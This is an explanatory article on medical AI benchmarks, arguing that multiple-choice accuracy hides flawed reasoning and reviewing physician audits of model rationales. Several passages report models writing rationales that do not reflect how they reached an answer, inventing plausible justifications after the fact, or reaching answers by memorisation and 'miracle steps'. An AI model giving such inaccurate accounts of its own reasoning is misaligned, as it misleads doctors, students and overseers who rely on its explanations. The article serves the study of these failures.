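# When Medical AI Gives the Right Answer for the Wrong Reasons: Benchmark Accuracy and the Quality of Clinical Reasoning

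## What medical benchmarks score and what they leave out

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key that researchers use to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of the questions are multiple-choice and come from examinations for doctors and medical students. On the best-known set, written in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the strongest models now answer about 95% of questions correctly. A model gets the same credit for a correct answer whether it reasoned well, badly or hardly at all.

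*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) reprints a typical short multiple-choice question. A 19-year-old woman has found a lump in her left breast. Her mother died of breast cancer at 40. The lump is 2 cm across, firm and mobile, her skin and nipple look normal, and she has no enlarged lymph nodes in her armpit. The candidate must choose the most likely diagnosis. The answer scored as correct is fibroadenoma, a benign tumour. The other options are fibrocystic changes, infiltrating ductal carcinoma (a cancer) and intraductal papilloma (a benign growth in a milk duct).

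Suppose a model answers A and explains that cancer is rare at 19 and that a firm lump that moves freely, with normal skin and no swollen nodes, is typical of a fibroadenoma. Now suppose it answers A but explains that the lump is painless and that a mother's breast cancer makes a benign tumour more likely than a malignant one. The case description contains nothing about pain, and the second claim reverses the effect of family history. Both responses earn one mark, because the marking program compares only the letter with the key. The letter is the model's final answer, and the explanation is its rationale, whether the model writes it before or after the letter. Accuracy, the number that developers publish, is the share of questions on which the final answer matches the key.

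### The question sets

*Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) lists four sets of text questions as the usual proxies for medical ability: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical parts of MMLU.

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set of questions from real and mock medical board examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. A "MedQA score" usually means a score on the US part, which has 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them reserved for testing. Many questions describe a patient in about a hundred words, then ask for the diagnosis, the best treatment, the next examination or the mechanism of the disease. To comply with fair-use law, the team shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each US question, leaving four.

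MedMCQA has shorter questions, about 13 words on average. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) collected some 193,000 of them, each with four options, from India's entrance examinations for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests. Each question comes with a written explanation of the solution, which could in principle serve as a standard for judging a model's rationale. Singhal and colleagues decided against using the explanations and long answers in such datasets this way because they came from inconsistent sources and were not written for that purpose.

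*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from the titles of research articles, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Two MD candidates labelled the questions, one who could see the conclusion and one who could not, and discussed their disagreements. The test has 500 questions.

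MMLU is a general exam with 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected the questions for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* from free online material, including USMLE practice questions. Singhal and colleagues treat six of the subjects as medical: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine (the source of the breast-lump question) and college biology. These six subjects have 1,089 test questions in total.

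The NEJM Image Challenge, a quiz from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, adds a picture that the model has to interpret before it chooses an option. Physicians audited the explanations given on this quiz by GPT-4 with Vision, an OpenAI model that accepts images.

### How an answer becomes a mark

In the original MMLU procedure, models could not write an explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues ended every prompt with "Answer:", compared the probabilities the model assigned to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and counted the most probable letter as its choice.

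Two years later, researchers began asking models to show their reasoning as well. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) used prompts such as "Let's think step by step" to make a model write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning before the final answer. With such prompts and some further techniques, GPT-3.5 reached 60.2% on MedQA, just over the pass mark. Singhal and colleagues sampled eleven chains of thought for each question and took the most common final answer, which raised their model's MedQA accuracy by more than seven percentage points over prompting without chains of thought. The scored answer therefore doesn't come from any single chain of thought, and some of the eleven may contradict one another.

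Current models write out their reasoning without a special prompt, so the marking program has to find the letter in a longer text. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, uses a program that strips away leftover reasoning, standardizes capitals and punctuation, and accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both. If that fails, the program searches near phrases such as "the answer is" and tries to skip negated mentions such as "not C". It has known faults that deny models marks they deserved. It rejects a right answer that appears only in the middle of a paragraph, and it rejects a wrong letter followed by the text of the right option. The program doesn't deduct marks for bad reasoning, because it discards the reasoning before it looks for the answer.

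Developers have good reasons to mark multiple-choice answers against a key. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard metric. Yang and colleagues point out that a computer can do the marking at any scale, and that nobody needs medical expertise. It is also cheap. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) put 3,076 questions to each of twelve models for a total of $60.60, and the cheapest model answered the whole set for 16 cents. Laboratories that use the same questions can also compare their results without first agreeing on how strictly a physician should grade.

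The same convenience makes the score useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a model so that it produces more of whatever earns a reward. Warner and colleagues show how to use some of their benchmarks this way. In their demonstration on MedMCQA, the model received a point whenever it selected the correct option. Like the test score, this reward depends only on the final answer, so it gives the model no direct incentive to get the intermediate steps right.

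### Where scores stand in 2026

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models in September 2026. The table compares their best results with the best result when each test set was published and with the human figure that researchers usually quote.

| Set | Choices | Best model at publication | Best of fourteen models, September 2026 | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US) | 4 | 36.7% (2020) | 94.7% | 87% |
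| MedMCQA | 4 | 47% (2022) | 83.8% | 90% |
| PubMedQA | yes, no, maybe | 68.1% (2019) | 81.6% | 78% |

The figures in the human column measure different things. The 90% for MedMCQA is the average mark of the top candidates in the real examinations. The 78% for PubMedQA is the accuracy of a single person on the task. The 87% for MedQA equals the estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues for a candidate at the 95th percentile of the licensing examination. None of the three measures how practising doctors perform with patients, and "expert level" in reports of these scores refers only to these figures.

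The fourteen models did not include Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so the true maximum may be a little higher. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 95.84% on MedQA and above 91% on every medical subject of MMLU in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026). It scored 90.0% on MedMCQA in *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (2025), level with the top human candidates and well above the 83.8% in the table. Part of that gap probably comes from differences in how the tests were run, because the older GPT-4o scored 84.5% in the same 2025 evaluation, ahead of all fourteen models in the later one. GPT-4o's MedQA scores also differ by about two points between the two GPT-5 evaluations, so a difference of one or two points between models tested by different teams means very little.

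Models have hardly any room left to improve on MedQA. A score of 94.7% on its 1,273 questions means 68 wrong answers, and GPT-5's 95.84% means 53. The four leading models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison have overlapping confidence intervals on every benchmark. PubMedQA scores have stalled at a lower level, and the best score in 2026 is less than half a percentage point above the 81.2% that GPT-4 achieved in 2023.

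Some of the remaining errors are faults in the tests. All twelve models in the main comparison missed 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the one in the key. A newer language model used to audit the 107 keys classified 65 of them as wrong, outdated or ambiguous, though no clinician has confirmed those classifications. A practising physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found MedQA questions that depend on a missing photograph, and a MedMCQA question whose four options were "A", "B", "C" and "D". A model that answers such a question correctly cannot have reasoned from the evidence, because the question omits it.

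Benchmark builders have responded with harder questions. *MedXpertQA* (2025) contains 4,460 items from examinations at licensing level or above, and GPT-5 scored only 54.8% on it in the 2025 evaluation. Harder questions widen the gaps between models' scores, which makes it possible to rank the models again, but the scores still depend on the final answer.

### What a multiple-choice item can observe of clinical reasoning

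A doctor with a new patient gathers findings, summarises the problem, weighs alternative diagnoses, chooses tests and treatment, and revises the diagnosis as results come in. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a cycle that new evidence can restart. The doctor forms hypotheses from the first findings (abduction), works out what each hypothesis predicts and which test would distinguish them (deduction), and combines the evidence to settle on the most probable one (induction).

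A sample question from MedQA shows how much of this is already done for the candidate. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. He and his girlfriend consistently use condoms, but he had unprotected sex with someone else on a recent trip. His urine contains white blood cells, and the urine culture is negative. The options are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis, and the correct answer is chlamydia.

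In a clinic, someone would have had to ask about the trip in a way that got an honest reply, and to order the culture. The question writer has already gathered this information, so the question cannot test whether a candidate would have gathered it. The writer also chose which facts to include, so a candidate can assume that most of them matter.

The model does have to summarise the problem. Jin and colleagues, who built MedQA, say that a system must extract and interpret the symptoms from the long description before it can match them to medical knowledge. A good summary here might be "young man with urethral symptoms, white cells in the urine and no growth on routine culture". But the model doesn't submit a summary for marking, so an examiner can only infer from a right answer that it probably formed a reasonable one.

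The question tests only one part of weighing diagnoses, the choice among four options. The model has to choose chlamydia over three alternatives, two of them unlikely, but does not have to suggest it unprompted. Gonorrhoea, which most doctors would consider at once in this patient, is not listed. Yang and colleagues object more generally that nobody supplies a list of options in real care. A model could answer correctly without being able to explain why gonorrhoea is less likely or say whether the patient needs treatment for both.

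Other items require the model to choose the next test or the best treatment, so the format does cover that stage, again as a single choice from a list. It cannot show whether the model would have thought of the test without seeing it listed, or in what order it would have proceeded. It also cannot show whether the model would revise its answer, because the model receives all the evidence at once, answers once, and never gets a later result that conflicts with that answer.

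Benchmark scores are still useful. Singhal and colleagues call accuracy on these question sets a robust measure, though one that omits important details. A model that fails most licensing questions almost certainly lacks knowledge that a doctor needs. For that reason, Yang and colleagues accept the tests as a screen and suggest that a model that cannot reach 60% on MedQA may not merit clinical evaluation. But even the smallest models in the 2026 comparison reach 60%, so MedQA now screens out very few models.

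### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

Judging the reasoning, which the mark leaves out, requires a standard separate from the answer key. Reasoning is sound when its steps are factually right, fit the case and support the conclusion. An intermediate step is any one claim or inference on the way to the answer, such as reading a finding, recalling a fact or excluding a diagnosis. Singhal and colleagues used similar criteria when they had clinicians rate models' long answers to consumers' health questions for correct comprehension, correct recall of knowledge and valid reasoning. In the breast-lump example, the explanation is unsound because the painless lump it mentions does not fit the case and its claim about the mother's cancer is false. Together with the correct choice, A, it makes a flawed-but-correct answer, which is one where the final answer matches the key although at least one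 intermediate step is wrong.

A rationale is faithful when it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that a model may reason through a case, recognise the answer among the options or remember the question from its training data, and that all of these produce the same score. They can also produce the same rationale. A model that has memorised the answer to the breast-lump question can still write the textbook account of a mobile lump in a young woman, which would be sound reasoning but unfaithful. Another model might actually treat a mother's cancer as a sign of a benign tumour and write that. Its rationale would be faithful though unsound, and would be more useful than the first to a developer looking for the fault.

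A physician can assess soundness by comparing the rationale with the case. To test faithfulness, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by altering the written reasoning or the question and recording whether the final answer changes, because a fluent account of how the model reached its answer reads the same whether or not it is true.

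## How flawed steps can lead to the right answer

A model's reasoning can be sound or flawed, and its final answer can match the key or not. The table shows all four combinations for the breast-lump question, where the key is fibroadenoma.

| | Final answer matches the key | Final answer does not match the key |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | The model cites the patient's age and the mobile lump, and picks fibroadenoma. | The model cites the same evidence but writes the wrong letter, or the key itself is wrong. |
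| Flawed reasoning | The model claims that a mother's cancer makes a benign tumour more likely, and picks fibroadenoma. | The model treats the mother's cancer as decisive, and picks carcinoma. |

Accuracy counts everything in the left-hand column and ignores the rows.

Right answers and sound reasoning are related, but loosely. In a 2022 study by Liévin and colleagues, a medical expert read 50 chains of thought that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote in answer to USMLE questions. Of the 16 that led to a right answer, four showed wrong or insufficient knowledge, two contained an incorrect reasoning step, and in one the model misread the question. Of the 34 that led to a wrong answer, 29 contained an incorrect reasoning step, but 20 also contained a correct one. A right answer was therefore evidence of better reasoning, at least in this small sample from a model that got most of the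 questions wrong.

It is harder to confirm that a model reasoned soundly but gave a wrong answer, because the answer key is often disputed in such cases. One PubMedQA question asks whether the Barthel index, a score for how well someone manages daily activities, is enough on its own to measure outcome after a stroke. The keyed answer is "yes", but all twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison answered "no". Some of them may have read the source abstract correctly.

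People can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* describes a study in which paediatric trainees wrote down their reasons for each answer in a test of clinical judgement. Some gave incorrect reasoning for correct responses, and others gave sound reasoning for responses that scored poorly.

### Ways of reaching the key without sound reasoning

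A test-taker can choose the right option by rejecting the other three, even for false reasons. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) checked for this in four open models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The models answered 108 questions from Spain's residency examination and gave a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. Another language model then compared those reasons with physicians' published commentary. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of correct answers included an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option.

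In one question, an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease has developed clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips, and the correct answer is lung cancer. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, rejected pulmonary fibrosis because it "is not usually associated with digital clubbing", but fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing. In the commentary, the physician rejected it because fibrosis would not have caused clubbing so suddenly. The percentages are probably somewhat too high, since no physician checked the grading and the grader sometimes misjudged reasons for rejecting negatively worded options.

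A model can also get the right answer by choosing the most common diagnosis. Fibroadenoma is the most common breast lump in young women, so a model that chose it for every 19-year-old with a lump would usually be right but would miss the rare patient with cancer. Doctors rightly use base rates too, but relying on them alone is a flaw because the patient's findings may point to something less common.

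A third possibility is that the model recalls the question from training. The strongest models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested could reconstruct about a quarter of hidden questions from the answer options alone, which suggests that they had seen those questions before but doesn't prove that they answered from memory.

The effect of recall on written reasoning is easier to see in mathematics. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a small model whose training had rewarded only right final answers. It sorts the flaws in the model's competition solutions that reached the right answer into six types. In one type, called a miracle step, the right answer appears with no valid derivation before it. For example, one problem asked for every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. The model tried two pairs that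 failed, then tried the correct pair without showing where it came from, checked it for n = 1 and stated that the problem was solved.

Mang and colleagues then had the model answer without written reasoning. The right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of flaw. They think memorisation is a likely contributor. But allowing 64 candidates is generous, and the result shows only that the model could somehow reach these answers without the derivation.

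Once a model has an answer, it can compose a rationale to fit. Mang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models were biased towards particular answers and invented plausible justifications for them. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if flawed steps come from uncertainty about the answer, supplying the right answer should improve the steps. They tested this in a pilot study.

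Ling and colleagues ran four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with and without the right answer in the prompt. In the first test, PRMBench, a model receives a mathematical solution with a planted error and has to identify which steps are valid. The researchers compared the two conditions for each model on three classes of error. Of the 12 comparisons, 11 showed no significant difference and one showed a negligible gain.

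In the second test, the models wrote their own reasoning, and ROSCOE, a set of automatic metrics, scored it. On school arithmetic problems, having the answer lowered all four models' scores by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose on one set of reading-comprehension questions, mostly because ROSCOE compares the steps for that set with the correct option, which the models had copied into their steps. The other two sets showed no consistent change.

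Ling and colleagues attribute the flaws to the structure of the reasoning rather than to doubt about the answer. Their pilot is too limited to support that conclusion, because PRMBench measures how well a model spots errors in someone else's solution, ROSCOE measures logic only crudely, and none of the questions were medical. Still, the narrower result gives no support to the idea that a model that knows the answer will write better steps.

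### The same mistake in two patients

Some errors don't change the final answer. Mang and colleagues give the example of a solver who finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value. Similarly, in medicine, a wrong calculation can still lead to the right choice between two doses.

The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, in millilitres per minute:

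clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), then × 0.85 for women

Suppose a drug needs a lower dose when clearance is below 50 mL/min, and a model always leaves out the factor of 0.85. Its first patient is a woman of 60 who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL. The model gets 80 instead of 68. Both figures are above 50, so it correctly chooses the full dose. The next patient is a woman of 70 who weighs 57.6 kg and has the same creatinine. The model gets 56 and again chooses the full dose, but the correct figure is 47.6, so she needs the lower dose.

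The omission changes the choice only when the model's figure for a woman falls between 50 and about 59 (50 divided by 0.85). The model would get full marks on a test with no women in that range. The omission also inflates every woman's result by about 18%, so every dosing error it causes gives too much of the drug.

A second error can hide the first. If the model also misreads the older woman's age as 80, it gets 48 and chooses the lower dose for her after all. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators check mathematical solutions step by step. They counted calculation errors as flaws even where another error might offset them, but let annotators ignore minor errors that did not affect the final answer.

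That rule excludes trivial slips from the count, but whether an error changes the answer depends on the numbers in the case. Leaving out the 0.85 doesn't change the first woman's dose, but it makes the second woman's too high. In general, a flawed step leads to a wrong answer when the next case differs in a way that the step is meant to handle.

### How many correct answers could be flawed

A little arithmetic shows how much flawed reasoning a high score could conceal. Let s be the share of questions on which a model reasons soundly, and assume for simplicity that sound reasoning always reaches the key. On the remaining questions the reasoning is flawed, but it still hits the key with probability g. Accuracy is then

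A = s + (1 − s)g

and the flawed share of the correct answers is (1 − s)g ÷ A. The table holds accuracy at 0.90 and varies g.

| g, chance that flawed reasoning hits the key | s, share of questions reasoned soundly | Flawed share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.875 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 100% |

In a test of 1,000 questions with g at 0.7, the model reasons soundly on about 667 and gets about 233 of the other 333 right, so about a quarter of its 900 correct answers come from flawed reasoning. The last row shows that a score of 90% is compatible with any flawed share unless something is known about g, though no one proposes that extreme as realistic.

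The simplifying assumption raises the estimate. If sound reasoning led to the answer marked correct on only 97% of questions, because some answer keys are wrong, the estimate would fall from 26% to about 20%.

Examiners have long used a special case of this formula. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) describes the usual correction, which subtracts a proportion of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. The Spanish residency examination in effect takes off a third of a mark for each wrong answer. On four-option questions, this gives the same result as setting g to 0.25 and solving for s, so a raw score of 90% becomes 86.7%. The correction assumes that a candidate either knows the answer or guesses at random, as Roberts explains in *Let's Talk About the "Correction for Guessing" Formula*.

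Real candidates often fall somewhere between knowing the answer and guessing blindly. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* lists partial knowledge and the ability to eliminate options among the factors that weaken the guessing model. If someone can rule out two wrong options of four, g, the chance of guessing right, doubles from 25% to 50%.

The format of the question matters as well. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that only one of 50 correct answers checked on math word problems came from incorrect reasoning. It attributes this to free-response answers being unlikely to be reached by coincidence. In the arithmetic experiments of *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024), only 1.2% of samples combined a wrong step with a right answer. Harder problems can produce more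 such cases, even when they aren't multiple choice. Mang and colleagues assembled 32 competition problems that their small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. On these problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers came from flawed reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25.

The Spanish results allow a rough estimate of g for medical questions. If every wrong answer came from flawed reasoning, the shares of flawed reasoning that Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues report imply a g of 0.18 to 0.34 for the four models, close to random guessing. These values are much closer to those at the top of the table than to 0.7. But the graders looked only at the reasons for rejecting wrong options, so they would have missed other flaws. The models also got 27% to 44% of the questions wrong, and a stronger model may have a higher g if its mistakes are smaller and change the answer less often.

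### When a reliable method might be enough

There is a serious argument that a model's flawed steps may matter little if it is right often enough across the cases it will be used on. Doctors rely on laboratory analysers whose inner workings they never inspect, and they prescribed some drugs for decades before anyone understood how those drugs worked. A record of good results justified both. The model's stated steps may not even be the ones that produced its answer, so a dependable answer can come with a poor explanation written afterwards.

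Reliability and soundness may also tend to improve together. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduced a metric that counts an attempt as successful only when both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. Models improved on it after training that rewarded only the final answer. This makes sense if sound reasoning matches the answer key more often than flawed reasoning, because it then earns more reward. But the advantage shrinks as g approaches 1, and rewarding only the answer can leave much flawed reasoning in place. When Mang and colleagues rewarded the whole solution, miracle steps fell by 71% compared with rewarding the answer alone.

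The argument from reliability is sound only if the model's record comes from cases like "the cases it will meet". The model that omits the 0.85 would choose the right dose almost every time in a clinic where few women have impaired kidneys, but it would often choose the wrong one on a ward full of small, elderly women. Its record at the clinic would not reveal this problem, but someone who read its steps could have predicted it from a single patient, even one whose dose was correct.

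The argument also applies only when nobody relies on the explanation. A doctor who reads the explanation to decide whether to trust a recommendation is relying on it, and so is a student. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues point out that in medical education, people mainly want the model's explanation. A student who believed MedGemma's explanation would get the lung-cancer question right but come away with a false belief about fibrosis.

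## What physicians find when they read the explanations behind correct answers

Judging whether an explanation is sound takes medical training, so the most direct way to count correct answers with flawed explanations is to have physicians read them. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-4 with Vision in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. The model is long out of date, but the study is still a good place to start because physicians graded the explanation behind every answer, and the study reported the results for correct answers separately.

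### The audit of GPT-4 with Vision

The study, co-led by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), used 207 NEJM Image Challenge questions published between January 2020 and February 2024. Each question has an image, a short description of the patient's symptoms, and five answer options. The researchers prompted the model to write three sections: a description of the image, any relevant medical knowledge not mentioned in the question, and step-by-step reasoning from both to an answer. The separate sections let graders see where a mistake occurred.

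Nine physicians took part, each covering a different group of specialties. They answered the questions in their own field, first from memory ("closed book") and then with internet searches ("open book"). Afterward, they marked each section of the model's rationale as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the official answer and explanation to refer to.

On accuracy alone, GPT-4 with Vision appeared to match physicians working from memory. It chose the right option on 81.6% of the questions, while the physicians scored 77.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model also correctly answered 36 of the 46 questions that the physicians had missed from memory. With searches, the physicians scored 95.2%.

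The physicians found a flaw in 35.5% of the rationales that accompanied a correct answer. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

| Part of the rationale | Share of correct answers with a flaw | Number out of 169 |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | 27.2% | 46 |
| Recalled knowledge | 8.9% | 15 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% | 21 |
| At least one part | 35.5% | 60 |

The counts for the three parts add up to 82, so some of the 60 answers had flaws in more than one part. Most of the flaws concern images, which text benchmarks such as MedQA do not contain. Between 21 and 36 of the correct answers (12% to 21%) had a flaw in knowledge or reasoning, depending on how many had both. Even this range may overstate the rate for text questions, because the reasoning section builds on the image description, and mistakes there can carry over.

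Two cases show what the graders objected to. In one, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis, a severe form of the infection, and cited several pieces of evidence, but it did not recognise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease process. The other case involved light-near dissociation, in which the pupils narrow when the patient looks at something close but respond poorly to light. The model chose the right option but gave no sound reason for excluding an Argyll Robertson pupil, which has the same sign but a very different cause.

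The second flaw seems more serious. The first would probably not have changed the patient's care, but a doctor who cannot explain why a patient does not have an Argyll Robertson pupil, a classic sign of late syphilis, may miss it in the next patient who does.

These figures also give a value for g, the chance that flawed reasoning still leads to the correct answer, in the formula A = s + (1 − s)g. The physicians found no flaw in the rationales for 109 of the 169 correct answers, so s, the share of all 207 questions answered with sound reasoning, is about 0.53. If the 38 wrong answers all came from flawed reasoning too, then 60 of the 98 answers with flawed reasoning were correct, and g is about 0.61.

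That is three times the rate of blind guessing among five options, and well above the 0.18 to 0.34 implied by the Spanish residency examination. One likely reason is that a model can misread the picture and still answer correctly when the text already points to the diagnosis. Another is that these graders looked for more kinds of flaws.

A model with 95% accuracy and the same g would have flawed reasoning behind about 8% of its correct answers. If g rose to 0.8, that share would be 21%. Higher accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a smaller share of correct answers will have flawed reasoning behind them.

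### How firm the 35.5% is

With only 169 correct answers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 28% to 43% because of sampling error alone. The larger uncertainty is whether Jin and colleagues counted rationales marked "partially correct" as flawed. They do not say, but they almost certainly did. Their grading guide reserves "incorrect" for reasoning that leads to a wrong conclusion, so a grader who followed it could not have given that mark to the reasoning behind a correct answer. Yet they report flawed reasoning behind 21 correct answers.

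"Partially correct" covers skipped steps, minor logical flaws and, for images, inaccuracies that do not significantly affect the overall interpretation. The 35.5% therefore includes both mistakes that could mislead a doctor and omissions that few would notice. If half of the 60 flawed rationales contained only trivial faults, the flawed share would fall to 18% and g to 0.44.

Only one physician graded each rationale in the main analysis. To see how far graders agree, the team had additional physicians grade the 34 internal-medicine questions and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

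kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means graders agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.70 for reasoning, 0.56 for recalled knowledge and 0.47 for image descriptions, which produced most of the flaws. If two graders each called 27% of image descriptions flawed, they would agree on about 61% of the descriptions by chance. A kappa of 0.47 would raise this to 79%, so they would still disagree on about one in five.

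Across the nine specialties, the physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more hidden flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.917. Weaker graders may therefore have missed some flaws, which would make 35.5% an underestimate. But each physician graded a different specialty, so the pattern could also come from differences between the questions.

All the graders knew the right answer before they read the rationale. This could have made them lenient, since a rationale that reaches the right answer is easy to accept. It could also have made them strict, if they marked the model down for omitting details that the official explanation included. Nobody can tell which effect was stronger without grades from physicians who did not see the answer key.

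The share of correct answers with flawed explanations also changed as the project grew. An earlier poster, Jin's *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, reported 88.0% accuracy and flaws in 27.3% of correct answers. Those percentages fit a set of 100 questions, and the team ran its first 100 questions months before the other 107. If the early grades stayed the same, the model answered 81 of the later 107 questions correctly, and 36 of those 81 answers (44%) were flawed. The flawed share may therefore depend heavily on which questions a study includes.

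### How often physicians' own reasoning is wrong

Jin and colleagues did not grade the physicians' explanations, although they planned to do so in later work. A dermatologist who had to describe every photograph in writing would also leave things out or get them wrong. Without a comparable figure for physicians, it is hard to say whether 35.5% is unusually high.

The closest comparison is *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), a research letter by Stephanie Cabral and colleagues in Boston. Mitchell (2024) describes the method in *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*. The researchers recruited 21 attending physicians, who are fully trained, and 18 residents, who are still in specialist training. Each physician worked through one of 20 simulated cases in four stages, from the first complaint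 to test results, and at every stage listed possible diagnoses and justified them. GPT-4 did all 20 cases under the same instructions.

The main measure was the Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA) score, a ten-point scale for how well someone documents clinical reasoning. It gives up to four points for the case summary and up to two each for the list of diagnoses, the explanation of the leading diagnosis and the discussion of alternatives. The researchers also recorded whether a response contained incorrect reasoning. MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* reports the results.

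| | Median R-IDEA score | Responses with incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 13.8% |
| Attending physicians | 9 | 12.5% |
| Residents | 8 | 2.8% |

GPT-4 made reasoning errors about as often as the attending physicians did, and much more often than the residents. These rates are based on small counts, with errors in 11 of GPT-4's 80 responses (13.8%) and two of the residents' 72. The residents made surprisingly few errors even though they had the lowest documentation scores. They may have written less, which would have lowered their scores for completeness but left fewer claims that could be wrong.

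This comparison makes it risky to treat every flaw in a model's rationale as a sign that it reasons worse than a doctor. But it doesn't provide the missing baseline for the image quiz, because the researchers counted incorrect reasoning in all responses, whether or not the diagnosis was right, and their cases had no answer options. For a direct comparison, physicians would have to write rationales for the same quiz questions, and graders would have to assess all the rationales without knowing which came from the model.

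The R-IDEA score cannot fill the gap, because it measures how complete and well organised the reasoning is, and GPT-4 had both the highest score and the most errors. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reports that a newer model, OpenAI's o1-preview, received a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses to the same cases, compared with 47 for GPT-4 and 28 for attending physicians. The difference between GPT-4 and physicians is smaller in *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, which reports a median score of 7.5 for GPT-4 and 7.0 for residents.

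Reasoning can also score highly when the answer is wrong. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 recent models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in which the model had to request each test result. Average accuracy across diagnosis, alternatives and treatment was 56%. Seventeen of the models showed their reasoning in full, and 91% of their reasoning traces scored at least 6 on an adapted R-IDEA scale, the threshold for high quality.

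A language model graded the reasoning, and one of the researchers checked 50 of the 1,008 grades. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that the reasoning was coherent at each stage but rested on too little information, since a model that never requests a genetic test can still write a sensible account of the results it has. An R-IDEA score therefore cannot replace checking each claim against the case.

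### Newer audits mostly read the wrong answers

Three audits examined the kinds of reasoning errors that later models make, mainly in questions the model had got wrong. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) examined DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model that shows its chain of thought. *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) examined OpenAI's o1. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

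| Audit | Test | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Answers classified by type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moëll and colleagues | 100 MedQA questions | 93 | 7 | 7 wrong |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,273 MedQA questions | 1,210 | 63 | 37 wrong |
| Diyasena and colleagues | 193 questions, six runs each | 1,112 | 46 | 46 wrong |

Reviewing only the wrong answers saves expensive physician time, since classifying 46 explanations takes far less work than reading 1,158. Wrong answers are also the obvious place to look for errors. But a study designed this way cannot count correct answers with flawed reasoning.

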